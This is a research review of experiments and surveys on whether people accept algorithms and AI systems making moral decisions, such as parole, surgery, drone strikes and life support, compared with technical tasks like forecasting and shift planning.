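# Public aversion to machines making moral decisions and acceptance of machines in technical ones

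## The claim and how it is tested

Since 2018, psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether people will accept machines as decision-makers. Acceptance seems to depend on the kind of decision. Many people object when an algorithm, an AI system or a robot decides who gets parole or whether an injured child has a risky operation. They object less, and sometimes prefer the machine, when the task is to forecast sales or estimate a number. Parole and risky surgery are moral decisions, which people see as a matter of right and wrong, usually because they can harm someone or limit a person's resources, freedom or rights. Forecasts, routes, timetables and stock levels are technical decisions, which people see as a matter of getting a measurable result right. Because both definitions depend on how people see a decision, two people can classify the same task differently.

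The strong form of the claim is that people will not let machines make moral decisions but will let them make technical ones. The weak form is that acceptance falls as the moral weight of a decision rises, with no particular point at which people start to refuse.

To support the strong form, an experimenter would have to put moral and technical tasks through the same procedure and find a sharp drop between them, with most people saying of the moral tasks that a machine should not decide at all. The refusal would also have to survive good performance. Resistance that fades once the machine is good enough is a performance objection, and a boundary made of performance objections would move every time the machines improved. A principled objection stays however well the machine performs, and the strong claim needs objections of that kind. The weak form needs much less: a downward slope in acceptance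 across tasks of growing moral weight, even a gentle slope with exceptions. (Some experimenters measure the weight directly, by asking people how far their view reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong, a rating called moral conviction.)

Evidence could also refute both forms of the claim by showing that people dislike machine deciders everywhere, or that they react to some other property that moral tasks tend to share. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, tested only the moral half of the claim and allowed that the aversion might also exist in non-moral domains.

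### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The older research on people and algorithms did not concern morality. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and found that simple statistical formulas beat human experts, who did not believe the result. *Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), named people's reluctance to rely on algorithms and looked for a cause.

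In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error in the admissions task, and 90 to 97% more in a second task about air passenger numbers. Yet people who had watched the model chose it less often than people who had not, and in most of the studies this held even among those who had seen it beat the human. Average confidence in the model, on a five-point scale, was 3.04 among people who had seen no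 forecasts and 2.49 among those who had watched the model. Seeing their own mistakes barely lowered people's confidence in their own forecasts.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern with a different method. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds; the true figure was 164), and let them revise the guess. Half the participants read that the advice came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. The measure was weight on advice:

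(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 143, is advised 163 and moves halfway, to 153, scores 0.5. The average score was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as people's. The gap held when participants forecast the rank of pop songs, and even when they predicted whom a stranger would find attractive. The researchers asked 119 of their academic colleagues to predict the result of the attraction study, and on average the colleagues expected people to rely more on human advice. The preference for algorithmic advice was weaker when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters.

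These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how people respond after seeing an algorithm err. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the control groups, who had seen no results, chose the model more often than the human, though later papers often cite the work as proof of a general dislike of algorithms. Both teams also used questions with a correct answer, where a wrong guess cost the guesser a little money and hurt nobody else. So algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over a machine that does as well or better, already occurs on the technical side of the supposed boundary. The moral case would differ in that the aversion appears even when people have seen no error, a distinction that *Robo-investment aversion* draws explicitly.

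Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, note that writers now also apply the term to a preference for humans when nobody knows whether the human or the algorithm performs better, and even when the human does, in which case the preference looks sensible. They list a moral or emotional reaction as one of several causes, along with a wish for control, a belief that human experts know things an algorithm cannot, and a harsher response to a machine's errors than to a person's. Morewedge (2022), in *Preference for human, not algorithm aversion*, argues that much of the effect is bias in favour of oneself and other people. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates beliefs about ability from distaste for choosing an algorithm, which is close to the difference between performance and principled objections. Antoniou found no aversion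 when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. A person who picks the judge over the algorithm may therefore have reasons that have little to do with morality, and an experiment has to rule those out before it can support the claim.

### Four things "moral" can mean

Experimenters use the word "moral" for at least four features of a decision, and the features often travel together.

A decision may be called moral because somebody could die or lose a great deal. Such high stakes alone do not seem to make people refuse a machine, since airline passengers trust their lives to autopilots. A decision may also be called moral because helping one person leaves another worse off. Economists use a minimal version of this. In the studies that *Hiding Behind Machines* reviews, a decision counts as moral if it imposes costs or benefits on an uninvolved third party, so an experiment with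 small sums of money can qualify. Punishment also raises the question of what someone deserves. A parole board weighs the chance of a new crime, which an algorithm can estimate, but also remorse and the testimony of victims.

The fourth feature is care, meaning attention to a person as an individual. It also matters well outside moral decisions. According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people resist AI both for diagnosing skin cancer and for recommending films because they want either one fitted to them. The same article gives the example of a recruiter who regards screening CVs as impersonal, while the applicants regard it as very personal. A parole scenario involves stakes, punishment and care all at once, so a poor rating for a machine there cannot show which of them caused it.

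Ranking hospital patients is both a moral and a technical task. Health systems buy software that gives each patient a risk score, and patients with high scores get extra help. How well the software predicts is a technical matter, but somebody also has to choose what it predicts. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) reports on a widely used product that predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their illness. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which meant that even accurate cost forecasts could direct help to the wrong people. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

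The moral choice is easier to see in an emergency. *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage* had people choose between invented patients who differed in several respects at once. The chance of survival and the patient's age counted most, and whether a patient was already on a ventilator had no effect. Once someone has settled on a rule for weighing these factors, a computer can apply it, and the remaining question is whether it does so correctly. But error rates also have a moral side. *AI Triage in Primary Care* warns that a system tuned mainly to younger or majority-language patients may push others down the queue.

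### How to read the results

Most of the experiments randomly assign participants to read different versions of a scenario. For example, one group might read that a human driver makes the life-and-death choices in a new car, and the other that a computer program does. The two groups then differ, on average, only in what they read, so a gap between their answers can be attributed to the decider rather than to one group containing more people who like technology.

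Studies usually ask about permissibility, meaning how appropriate it is for a given decider to make the decision, whatever it decides. Bigman and Gray had participants rate three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that it is appropriate for this decider to make such decisions, that it should be the one to make them, and that it "should be forbidden" from making them. They reversed the last score and combined the three. Other researchers ask about the act instead of the decider, and the result can reverse. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes work in which participants found it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four. A person can consistently think that a robot should make the sacrifice and that nobody should have put a robot in that position. Scheutz and Malle also measure blame separately,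 because it does not simply follow permissibility.

Researchers compare results across different scales using Cohen's d, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. In the driving scenario, the human's average rating was 4.33 and the program's was 2.80, a gap of 1.53. The standard deviation was about 0.96, so d is 1.6. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly picked rating of the human is higher than one of the machine about 56 times in 100, and a d of 1.6 means about 87 times in 100. In the photograph experiment, d was 0.42 in the algorithm's favour.

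A large d shows a strong preference for the human, but not necessarily a refusal of the machine. In a parole scenario from the same series, the human committee averaged 3.42 and the computer 1.80, so d is 1.61, almost the same as in the driving scenario. But the driving program's rating of 2.80 is just below the middle of the scale, where people neither agree nor disagree, while 1.80 is close to outright rejection. People who would rather have a human driver may still tolerate a program. The strong claim needs machine ratings like the parole one, and reports that give only the gap omit those ratings.

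A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, gives a sense of the usual size. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found an average d of −0.21, where a minus sign means that people responded worse to AI than to a human. Their published *Descriptive Statistics* break the figure down by field:

| Field | Average d | Number of effects |
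| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| Entertainment and lifestyle | −0.18 | 81 |
| Healthcare | −0.19 | 55 |
| Investing and finance | −0.26 | 60 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |

The order of the fields gives some support to the weak claim, with law and welfare well below management. Healthcare fits less well because it is level with entertainment, and the transportation figure rests on very few effects. Tasks with serious consequences averaged −0.28 and the rest −0.17, a difference that could be due to chance. Few of the effects measure permissibility, because they mix feelings, judgements and actual use. The average was −0.42 for work published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for later work.

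*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a second meta-analysis, offers a rival explanation for the whole pattern. Coders rated each context on whether people see AI as more capable than humans and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People preferred AI where it seemed more capable and personal treatment was unnecessary (d = 0.27), and preferred humans everywhere else (d = −0.50). The scheme does not include morality, but many moral decisions would still be among those where people prefer humans, because people doubt the machine's ability or want a person to look at their case.

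Results also depend on whether participants see one decider or two. In separate evaluation, each person rates a human or a machine alone. In joint evaluation, they compare the two side by side and may notice things they would not have thought of when judging one. Logg and colleagues found that this made little difference, as 39 of 52 people who had to pick an adviser picked the algorithm. In the pooled data of Zehnle and colleagues, aversion was twice as strong when the same people responded to both (−0.38 against −0.19). Bigman and Gray found that a machine's better success rate won people over only in a direct comparison. To learn whether an objection is about performance, researchers therefore have to check whether participants could see the difference in performance.

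### Why it matters for government

Governments make both moral and technical decisions, often in the same office. Sunstein and Gaffe discuss tax collection, immigration and bail as areas where agencies and courts use algorithms or are likely to, and they expect serious public resistance. A tax authority has to plan its staffing, which is a technical task. It also has to choose whom to audit, which involves forecasting but also raises the moral question of who bears the burden of the audits. Sunstein and Gaffe cite evidence of racial discrimination by an algorithm in that task.

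If the strong claim is right, people could accept government by AI, meaning AI systems that hold public authority, for staffing plans but would refuse it for audits, bail hearings and asylum decisions, however accurate the system was. Under the weak claim, support would decline gradually as decisions became more serious, and better performance or giving a human the final decision might restore some of it.

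## Experiments on who may decide over life and death

If people object to machines making decisions, they should do so when somebody may die. Bigman and Gray chose such cases because they wanted the clearest moral decisions. Their nine studies cover driving, parole, surgery and drone strikes. In a typical study, about 240 people from the United States and Canada each read about one decider, human or machine, and rated from 1 to 5 how permissible it was for that decider to make the decision. They earned 20 or 30 cents on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

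### From driving to drone strikes

In the first two experiments, on driving and parole, participants were asked about the decider in general. In the parole version, they saw a picture of either a committee of legal experts, mental health experts and community representatives, or CompNet, a supercomputer that government agencies use for calculations and decisions. Participants in both experiments weren't told what the decider chose, so some may have rated the machine lower because they expected it to choose badly.

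Bigman and Gray therefore fixed the outcome in the next studies. In the medical version, a car has hit a child, Jason, who will probably be paralysed without an operation that carries a 5% risk of killing him. The operation cannot wait, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a computer system, HealthComp, decides to operate, and Jason dies. In the military version, a drone over a crowded suburb of Baghdad spots a man who looks like a known terrorist. Either Colonel Jones or CompNet decides to fire a missile, which kills four children on their way to school but not the man. Other participants read versions with better outcomes, in which Jason recovers the use of his body, or the missile kills the terrorist and leaves a few civilians with minor injuries.

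| Scenario | Human | Machine | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death driving decisions | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Operation, the child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike fails | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
| Drone strike fails, compassion not mentioned | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Drone strike, good and bad endings together | 3.53 | 1.90 | about 1.5 |
| Operation, the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

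(The paper gives no d for the drone study with two endings; 1.5 follows from its averages and standard deviations.)

The human scored higher than the machine every time, and the gap was never small. But Dr Jones got only 2.81 when the child died, and Colonel Jones 2.97 when the strike failed. Both scores are just under the middle of the scale, so participants had doubts about anyone making those decisions. In Jason's case, the missing parents may explain some of that doubt. The strong claim fits parole and the drone strikes best, since HealthComp's 2.71 after a successful operation is close to neutral.

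In the drone study with two endings, participants rated both the colonel and the computer higher after the success than after the failure (3.08 versus 2.37 on average), and the gap between the two did not change reliably. So the aversion to the machine is not only a fear that it will fail in the case at hand. It could still be a fear that the machine will fail in later cases, because one success is little evidence of how often it succeeds.

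The wording of some experiments also gave participants a reason to prefer the human. In the fatal operation and the first drone experiments, participants read that the human had a great capacity for emotional compassion and that the computer was "totally lacking" in it. To address this, Bigman and Gray repeated the failed drone strike experiment without those lines, and the gap narrowed from 1.28 points to 1.12. The successful operation experiment also left them out. The description seems to have increased the aversion, but most of the aversion remained without it.

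### The missing mind

Bigman and Gray attribute this aversion to machines seeming to lack a complete mind. Research on how people perceive minds distinguishes agency, the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, from experience, the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear or happiness. In the parole study, participants rated the decider on six abilities of each kind. They thought the computer, CompNet, could think to some extent but feel almost nothing. It scored 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

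To see whether those ratings account for the gap in permissibility, Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis, which splits a difference into the part that runs through some other variable and the part left over. The parole figures show how it works. CompNet's permissibility was 1.6 points below the committee's, and its agency was 1.15 points lower. Among people who read about the same decider and gave it the same score for experience, each extra point of agency went with about 0.68 points more permissibility. Multiplying 1.15 by 0.68 gives 0.78, which is the part of the gap that runs through agency. For experience the same sum is 2.50 × 0.07, or about 0.18. That leaves:

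1.60 = 0.78 (agency) + 0.18 (experience) + 0.64 (left over)

The published coefficients are half these sizes because the analysis codes the human as −1 and the machine as +1. Bigman and Gray then repeated the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of their data to see how much the two parts vary by chance, and both remained distinguishable from zero.

Perceived mind accounts for about 60% of the parole gap. In the operations and the failed drone strikes, the gap that remained after accounting for perceived mind was too small to distinguish from zero. The effects of agency and experience varied between cases, however. In the failed strike, experience accounted for about 0.86 points and agency for 0.20, nearly the reverse of parole, and in the successful operation only agency had a reliable effect. This may be because the method cannot separate agency from experience very well. That explanation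 is at least as likely as feeling mattering more for missiles than for parole, where victims' testimony and remorse would seem to call for feeling too.

Mediation analysis cannot show that seeing less mind *causes* people to object. Participants gave both ratings in one short sitting, and someone who dislikes the idea of a computer on the parole board may rate it lower on every later question. A third factor could also lower both ratings. Three of the six agency items were intelligence, foresight and the ability to think things through, which come close to competence. A person who scores CompNet low on those may simply expect it to make mistakes, and their objection would then be about performance. Hardly anyone credited the machine with feelings or denied them to the humans, so the analysis can only extrapolate to what people would think of a computer that feels.

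To test whether perceived mind affects permissibility, Bigman and Gray described a human decider, Colonel Jones, to 485 people as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. High agency raised the rated permissibility of his making the decision from 2.71 to 3.27, and high experience raised it from 2.76 to 3.24. Perceived mind therefore affects whom people will allow to decide about firing a missile, with agency and experience each adding about half a point.

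Bigman and Gray then tried to make the machine seem more able to feel. Participants heard a recording of HealthComp speaking, either in a flat computer voice that described itself as having no emotions or in an expressive voice that said it could feel. Permissibility was 2.29 with the flat voice and 2.43 with the expressive one, a difference that chance could easily produce. They suspect that two effects cancelled out. In their mediation analysis, the extra perceived mind raised permissibility, but something else lowered it, possibly people's unease at a machine that seems to have emotions. The recording was also not very convincing, since it raised the experience rating only from 1.14 to 1.95, while doctors in these studies got about 4. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) uses a simpler manipulation. It changes only a few words in the description of a machine, so that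 the machine appears more or less able to plan or to feel, and checks that readers notice.

### Advisers and success rates

The voice was one of three attempts to reduce the aversion. In another, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. In total, 68 wanted the machine involved and 96 wanted a human to have the final say.

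The third attempt varied success rates, in two versions. In the first, 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a 75% success rate, but 72% did when its rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. In the second, 482 people took part, and those who passed the comprehension checks each rated one decider, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%. All of them read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The success rate had no reliable effect on the ratings. Dr Jones with a 75% success rate scored 2.94, and HealthComp with a 95% rate scored 2.63.

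Bigman and Gray read the second result as a sign of how persistent the aversion is. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because a better record did not help the doctor either. The doctor's average was the same with both records, and the machine's was perhaps 0.3 points higher with the better one, if the groups were of similar size. The result would have pointed to an objection to machines as such if the better record had helped only the doctor. People seem to have given little weight to a percentage read in isolation, whether it described the doctor or the machine.

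Participants also answered different questions in the two versions, choosing who should decide in one and giving the usual rating of permissibility in the other. A person can choose HealthComp because it would save more children and still think it improper for a computer to decide such things. The versions therefore differed both in whether participants compared the decision-makers or judged one alone and in whether they chose or approved, and the experiments cannot show how much each difference contributed.

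Even so, the choice version suggests that the aversion is not fixed. On equal terms, 93% preferred the doctor, but only 28% still did when the machine failed 5 times in 100 and the doctor 25 times. Those 28% may object on principle, though some of them may just not have believed the failure rates. Most people seem to have a strong default preference for a human, which a large and visible advantage for the machine can overturn. In practice that advantage is hard to see, because somebody who hears that a hospital lets a computer decide about operations is, like the second group, judging one decider with nothing to compare it with.

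Bigman and Gray tested only one advantage, of 20 points, so their results also don't show how large an advantage would make people accept the machine. Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that is designed to measure this directly. They plan to ask participants how much better an autonomous weapon or an AI judge would have to be before they supported it, and to back the answers with a donation task that involves real money.

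### What the nine studies leave open

Bigman and Gray tested no technical task, so their paper alone supports only the claim that people prefer a human in these life-and-death cases and in parole. If the same participants had also rated CompNet at 1.8 for planning postal routes, the finding would have been that people dislike an unfamiliar supercomputer.

The participants were North Americans who did small jobs online. Their average age was in the mid-thirties, and they judged as bystanders. Bigman and Gray themselves wonder whether people would answer differently about their own child. They moved another medical experiment to the supplement because its results were ambiguous. Participants in that experiment often chose the machine.

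Nobody has ever used HealthComp, "an autonomous statistics-based computer system", so participants had to imagine what it would be like, more than four years before ChatGPT came out. Readers today have probably asked a chatbot about a rash or a contract, and may imagine HealthComp quite differently.

No independent team seems to have rerun these scenarios in their original form. Later researchers have changed the country, the decision or the question, so their results are more useful for judging how widely the aversion holds than for checking the first numbers.

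### Autonomous weapons in other countries

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three do not kill directly: finding supply routes on satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three are picking possible targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

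In every country, the non-lethal uses scored higher and the autonomous defence system scored lowest. Removing the human reduced support more when the system could kill. This is what one would expect if people cared about machines deciding over life and death. But the defence system's average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The middle of a 1-to-7 scale is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5 in one place.) In the other eight countries, the average respondent leaned, if only slightly, towards finding it appropriate for a machine to kill without human approval.

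That is far from CompNet's 1.69 out of 5. Part of the gap must come from the questions. A defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield is easier to accept than a computer that fires into a crowded suburb and kills schoolchildren. Jungherr and colleagues also showed all six uses to everyone and never asked about a human soldier doing the same job, so their survey measures tolerance but not the preference for a human that Bigman and Gray measured. A country average can also hide a large minority who reject the system outright.

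The same survey measured principled objection directly, through respondents' agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate basic ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. People who agreed more strongly were no less supportive of military AI across the six uses combined. They did rate the autonomous defence system lower, but this link was only about a quarter as strong as the link with general optimism about AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they assumed that other countries would have it anyway. These are correlations from one survey and cannot show causation, but they suggest that many people who endorse the principle apply it loosely in concrete cases.

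People's answers also depend on whether a question asks about limits. *Three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance, autonomous weapons* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that campaigns on AI policy, reports a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 US adults. The poll took place in March 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over those uses. The headline and the nine-country averages can both be right, since a person may find a defensive system fairly appropriate and still want rules for it.

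Experiments that vary the facts about a weapon show that its performance affects public attitudes. An American experiment on "killer robots", *Algorithmic Aversion?*, found that attitudes depend significantly on how error-prone people believe the weapons to be compared with human-operated systems. The political scientists Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, they gave people information about the risk of hitting the wrong target and varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. The risk information had similar effects in all four countries, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were the most supportive, which matches the high Chinese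 ratings in the nine-country survey.

Some people's views are probably easier to change than others', though. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that the stability of attitudes to autonomous weapons depends on moral conviction and on whether a person is concerned with the weapon's inherent features or its outcomes. In a 2020 draft of the same work, they stress that when a technology is still in development, apparent moral qualms may partly be uncertainty about whether it works. On this account, an average approval rating combines people whom a good safety record would persuade with people whose views it would not change.

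### Life support and the robot doctor

*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions*, a 2025 European study by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, is the closest successor in medicine to Bigman and Gray's work. It reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants, in English, Czech and Finnish. In the basic story, set in 2051, Andy has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident and will almost certainly not wake up. A human or robot doctor decides either to switch off his life support or to keep it on. Participants rated their approval of the decision on a 7-point scale.

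When the doctor switched off life support, English-speaking participants approved of the human's decision by 0.76 points more than the robot's, and Czech participants by 0.52. The published intervals imply a d of about 0.6 and 0.4. When the doctor kept Andy alive, it made no difference who had decided. Laakasuo and colleagues argue that this is a different effect from the one Bigman and Gray found, because a general aversion to machines making such decisions should lower approval for both choices. Their reasoning is sound up to a point, but they asked whether the decision was right, and a participant can approve of keeping a patient alive without thinking that a robot should have decided. Judgements of the decision do seem less consistent than judgements of the decider. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes an experiment by Komatsu and colleagues in which people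 judged a human and a robot alike.

The European team also tested machines as advisers, and found less support for them than Bigman and Gray, in whose study a doctor with computer advice got 64 votes. In the European scenarios, one doctor recommended switching off the life support and a second decided. Approval was highest when both were human and fell as more of the chain became artificial, even if a human junior doctor made the final decision on an AI's recommendation. The results may differ because Bigman and Gray's participants compared three arrangements and could see the computer's advice as an extra, whereas each participant here saw one chain, in which the AI had taken the place of a senior physician. Research on advice outside medicine has also found resistance to machines. In University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, the psychologists Simon Myers and Jim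 Everett report an aversion to artificial moral advisers across four studies with 2,604 participants, and more distrust of advisers who favour the greatest good overall.

The doctor's competence also affected approval. Laakasuo and colleagues described the doctor to 1,089 people either as precise and admired by colleagues or as someone who makes constant mistakes. When the robot and the human were both highly competent, approval of switching off the life support no longer differed reliably between them. But approval of keeping the patient alive now differed by 0.47 points, where there had been no gap before. A further experiment used only a robot doctor and varied its accuracy between 77% and 97%. Each additional percentage point raised approval by about 0.02 on the 7-point scale, or 0.4 points over the whole range. Allowing for the longer scale, this effect is close to the roughly 0.3 points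 that HealthComp may have gained from its better record, and it took almost 1,100 participants to detect. An understandable explanation of how the algorithm works raised approval by 0.21 points.

The researchers preregistered their hypotheses but report that none held consistently, so they ask readers to treat the whole series of experiments as exploratory. The evidence that the gap vanishes when a conscious patient asks to have a respirator removed is particularly weak. The gap there was 0.29 points and not significant, while in the three other ways of letting or helping the patient die it was at least 0.44 points and significant. But the experiment gave no clear evidence that these gaps differ from one another.

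*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews about who should receive a donor kidney. Most participants were cautious about AI, even when they were optimistic about what it can do. They named errors, bias against marginalised groups, and the loss of the human element as concerns. Two worried about a lack of empathy, which one of them called the scariest prospect of all, while others saw the machine's objectivity as an advantage. Many wanted human oversight, with experts making the final decision. The machine's inability to feel is evidently a real concern for some people, but so are several problems that affect whether it gets the answer right.

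### Cars without drivers

Participants in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) rated many uses of AI. A car that drives with no human on board averaged 3.43, slightly above AI that grades students' work without human review (3.23) and well above AI that makes hiring decisions without human review (2.73). Of these three, only the car can kill someone, so danger to life alone does not determine what people will accept.

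The framing of the question probably affects the answers. Bigman and Gray opened their driving experiment by telling participants that driving sometimes involves decisions of life and death, and then asked about who makes them. Someone asked about a driverless car without that introduction may think mostly about getting from one place to another, and so see driving as a technical task in which accidents happen. The same car can therefore fall on either side of the supposed boundary between moral and technical decisions, depending on how the question introduces it.

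### Whether the aversion has shrunk

Later experiments cannot settle this, because none repeats the 2018 wording with a comparable sample. The medical results show little sign of change. Among English-speaking participants, the gap over Andy's life support (d of about 0.6) is close to the gaps of 0.62 and 0.79 for Jason's operation. The gap among Czech participants is somewhat smaller, at about 0.4. However, the question was different, and both the robot doctor of 2051 and HealthComp are fictional.

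For weapons, machines were rated much higher in 2026 than in 2018, but the 2026 survey described a milder situation and covered more countries, so the rise cannot be attributed to time alone. Attitudes to AI in general seem to have become less negative, based on data pooled by Zehnle and colleagues. However, most of the pooled studies had nothing to do with life and death, and a change in the kinds of studies being run could produce the same trend.

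The best-supported reading is that people still prefer a human decider, at least in medicine, but that outright refusal of the machine looks less common than the parole and drone results suggested. This reading depends on comparing answers to different questions. Researchers could get a clearer answer cheaply by giving Jason's story to 240 people again, with a current AI model in place of HealthComp and the same three statements to rate. At the original rate of pay, the participants would earn $72 in total.

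## Experiments that compare moral and technical tasks

Bigman and Gray tested no technical task, so they could not show that people rejected the machine because the decisions were moral. Other researchers have compared several kinds of task using the same procedure. Nearly all of them found that acceptance of the machine depends on the task, but they disagree about which property of the task matters. Most of their moral tasks are also much milder than a drone strike.

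### Shifts, job applications and dates

*Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (Lee, 2018) compared four decisions that managers make about workers: choosing which machine parts a factory worker should check, calling in a barista at a few hours' notice because the café expects more customers, picking people to interview from thousands of applications, and judging a call-centre employee by the content and tone of recorded calls. Each of 228 Americans read about one of these decisions, made by either a manager or an algorithm, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair it was and how much they trusted the decider.

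Lee classed assigning work and planning shifts as needing mechanical skills, and hiring and evaluation as needing human ones. In a pilot test, 21 people broadly agreed. They expected an algorithm to do slightly better than a manager at the first two tasks and worse at the other two.

| Decision | Fairness, manager | Fairness, algorithm | Trust, manager | Trust, algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
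| Assigning maintenance work | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Planning café shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing whom to interview | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating call centre staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The manager had no reliable advantage in the first two decisions and a large one in the other two. For the call centre, the gap in fairness was about d = 2.4, which is larger than any gap in Bigman and Gray's series, although nobody in the story is in physical danger.

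Lee had predicted the reverse for hiring and evaluation, reasoning that those tasks leave more room for human bias. Participants gave the algorithm some credit for being unbiased, but most of those who read about it thought it would look for keywords, miss qualities that are hard to measure, or misread tone of voice. These doubts about its ability match the pilot test. People who trusted the manager often just said that hiring or evaluating staff was the manager's job.

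Participants rated the algorithm and the manager similarly in the café scenario, but this does not show that they accepted the algorithm. Both scored below the middle of the fairness scale because participants thought it unfair for anyone to call Riley in so late. Some added that an algorithm would not know how far he had to travel or what plans he had made. Planning shifts is a standard example of a technical task, but here it took away Riley's free afternoon, and he might well see that as a moral matter. The study was also small, with an average of 28 or 29 people per version, so the true gap in fairness for the café could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.6 points in the algorithm's favour to 1.3 in the manager's.

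Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, sort tasks by how objective they seem. Objective tasks involve measurable facts, while subjective ones are open to interpretation and depend more on opinion or intuition. Consumers in their research thought algorithms were better than human experts at analysing data and giving directions, but worse at hiring employees and recommending romantic partners.

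One experiment used four Facebook advertisements, which offered either financial or dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, the click rate was 1.8% with the human and 1.6% with the algorithm. For dating advice, the rates were 2.1% and 0.5%. Few people would call choosing a date a moral decision in the way that parole is one, so people can strongly prefer humans even for tasks with little moral weight.

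Tests of this sort have a known weakness, because Facebook's software chooses who sees each advertisement. Dr Hardisty of UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, points out that advertisers who compare click rates therefore don't get random assignment. Perhaps the software showed the advertisement for the dating algorithm to people who were less likely to click on anything. That probably can't explain a fourfold difference, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

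The better evidence comes from experiments that kept the task the same and changed only its description. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Boston University, 2020), participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Average reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The paper also reports that an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when it mentioned studies showing that "objective, quantifiable data" is the best way to choose whom to date. How technical a task seems to people therefore depends partly on how it is described.

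### The belief that algorithms only maximize

Hiring and evaluation differ from maintenance work in several ways at once, and neither Lee nor Castelo's team set out to measure moral weight. Dietvorst and Bartels measured it in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, and proposed that people object because they expect algorithms to maximize.

Maximization means deciding only by what yields the most of a chosen measurable outcome, as when a route planner picks the fastest road and ignores the view. It resembles consequentialism, the ethical theory that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Many people reject that theory in practice. They hold to rules such as "do no harm" even when breaking one would produce a better result, and they are offended when somebody weighs lives against money. They also tend to judge different cases by different standards,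 whereas a maximizer always applies the same one. Dietvorst and Bartels therefore expected people to tolerate maximization when little is morally at stake, and to object when a decision trades one person's interests against another's.

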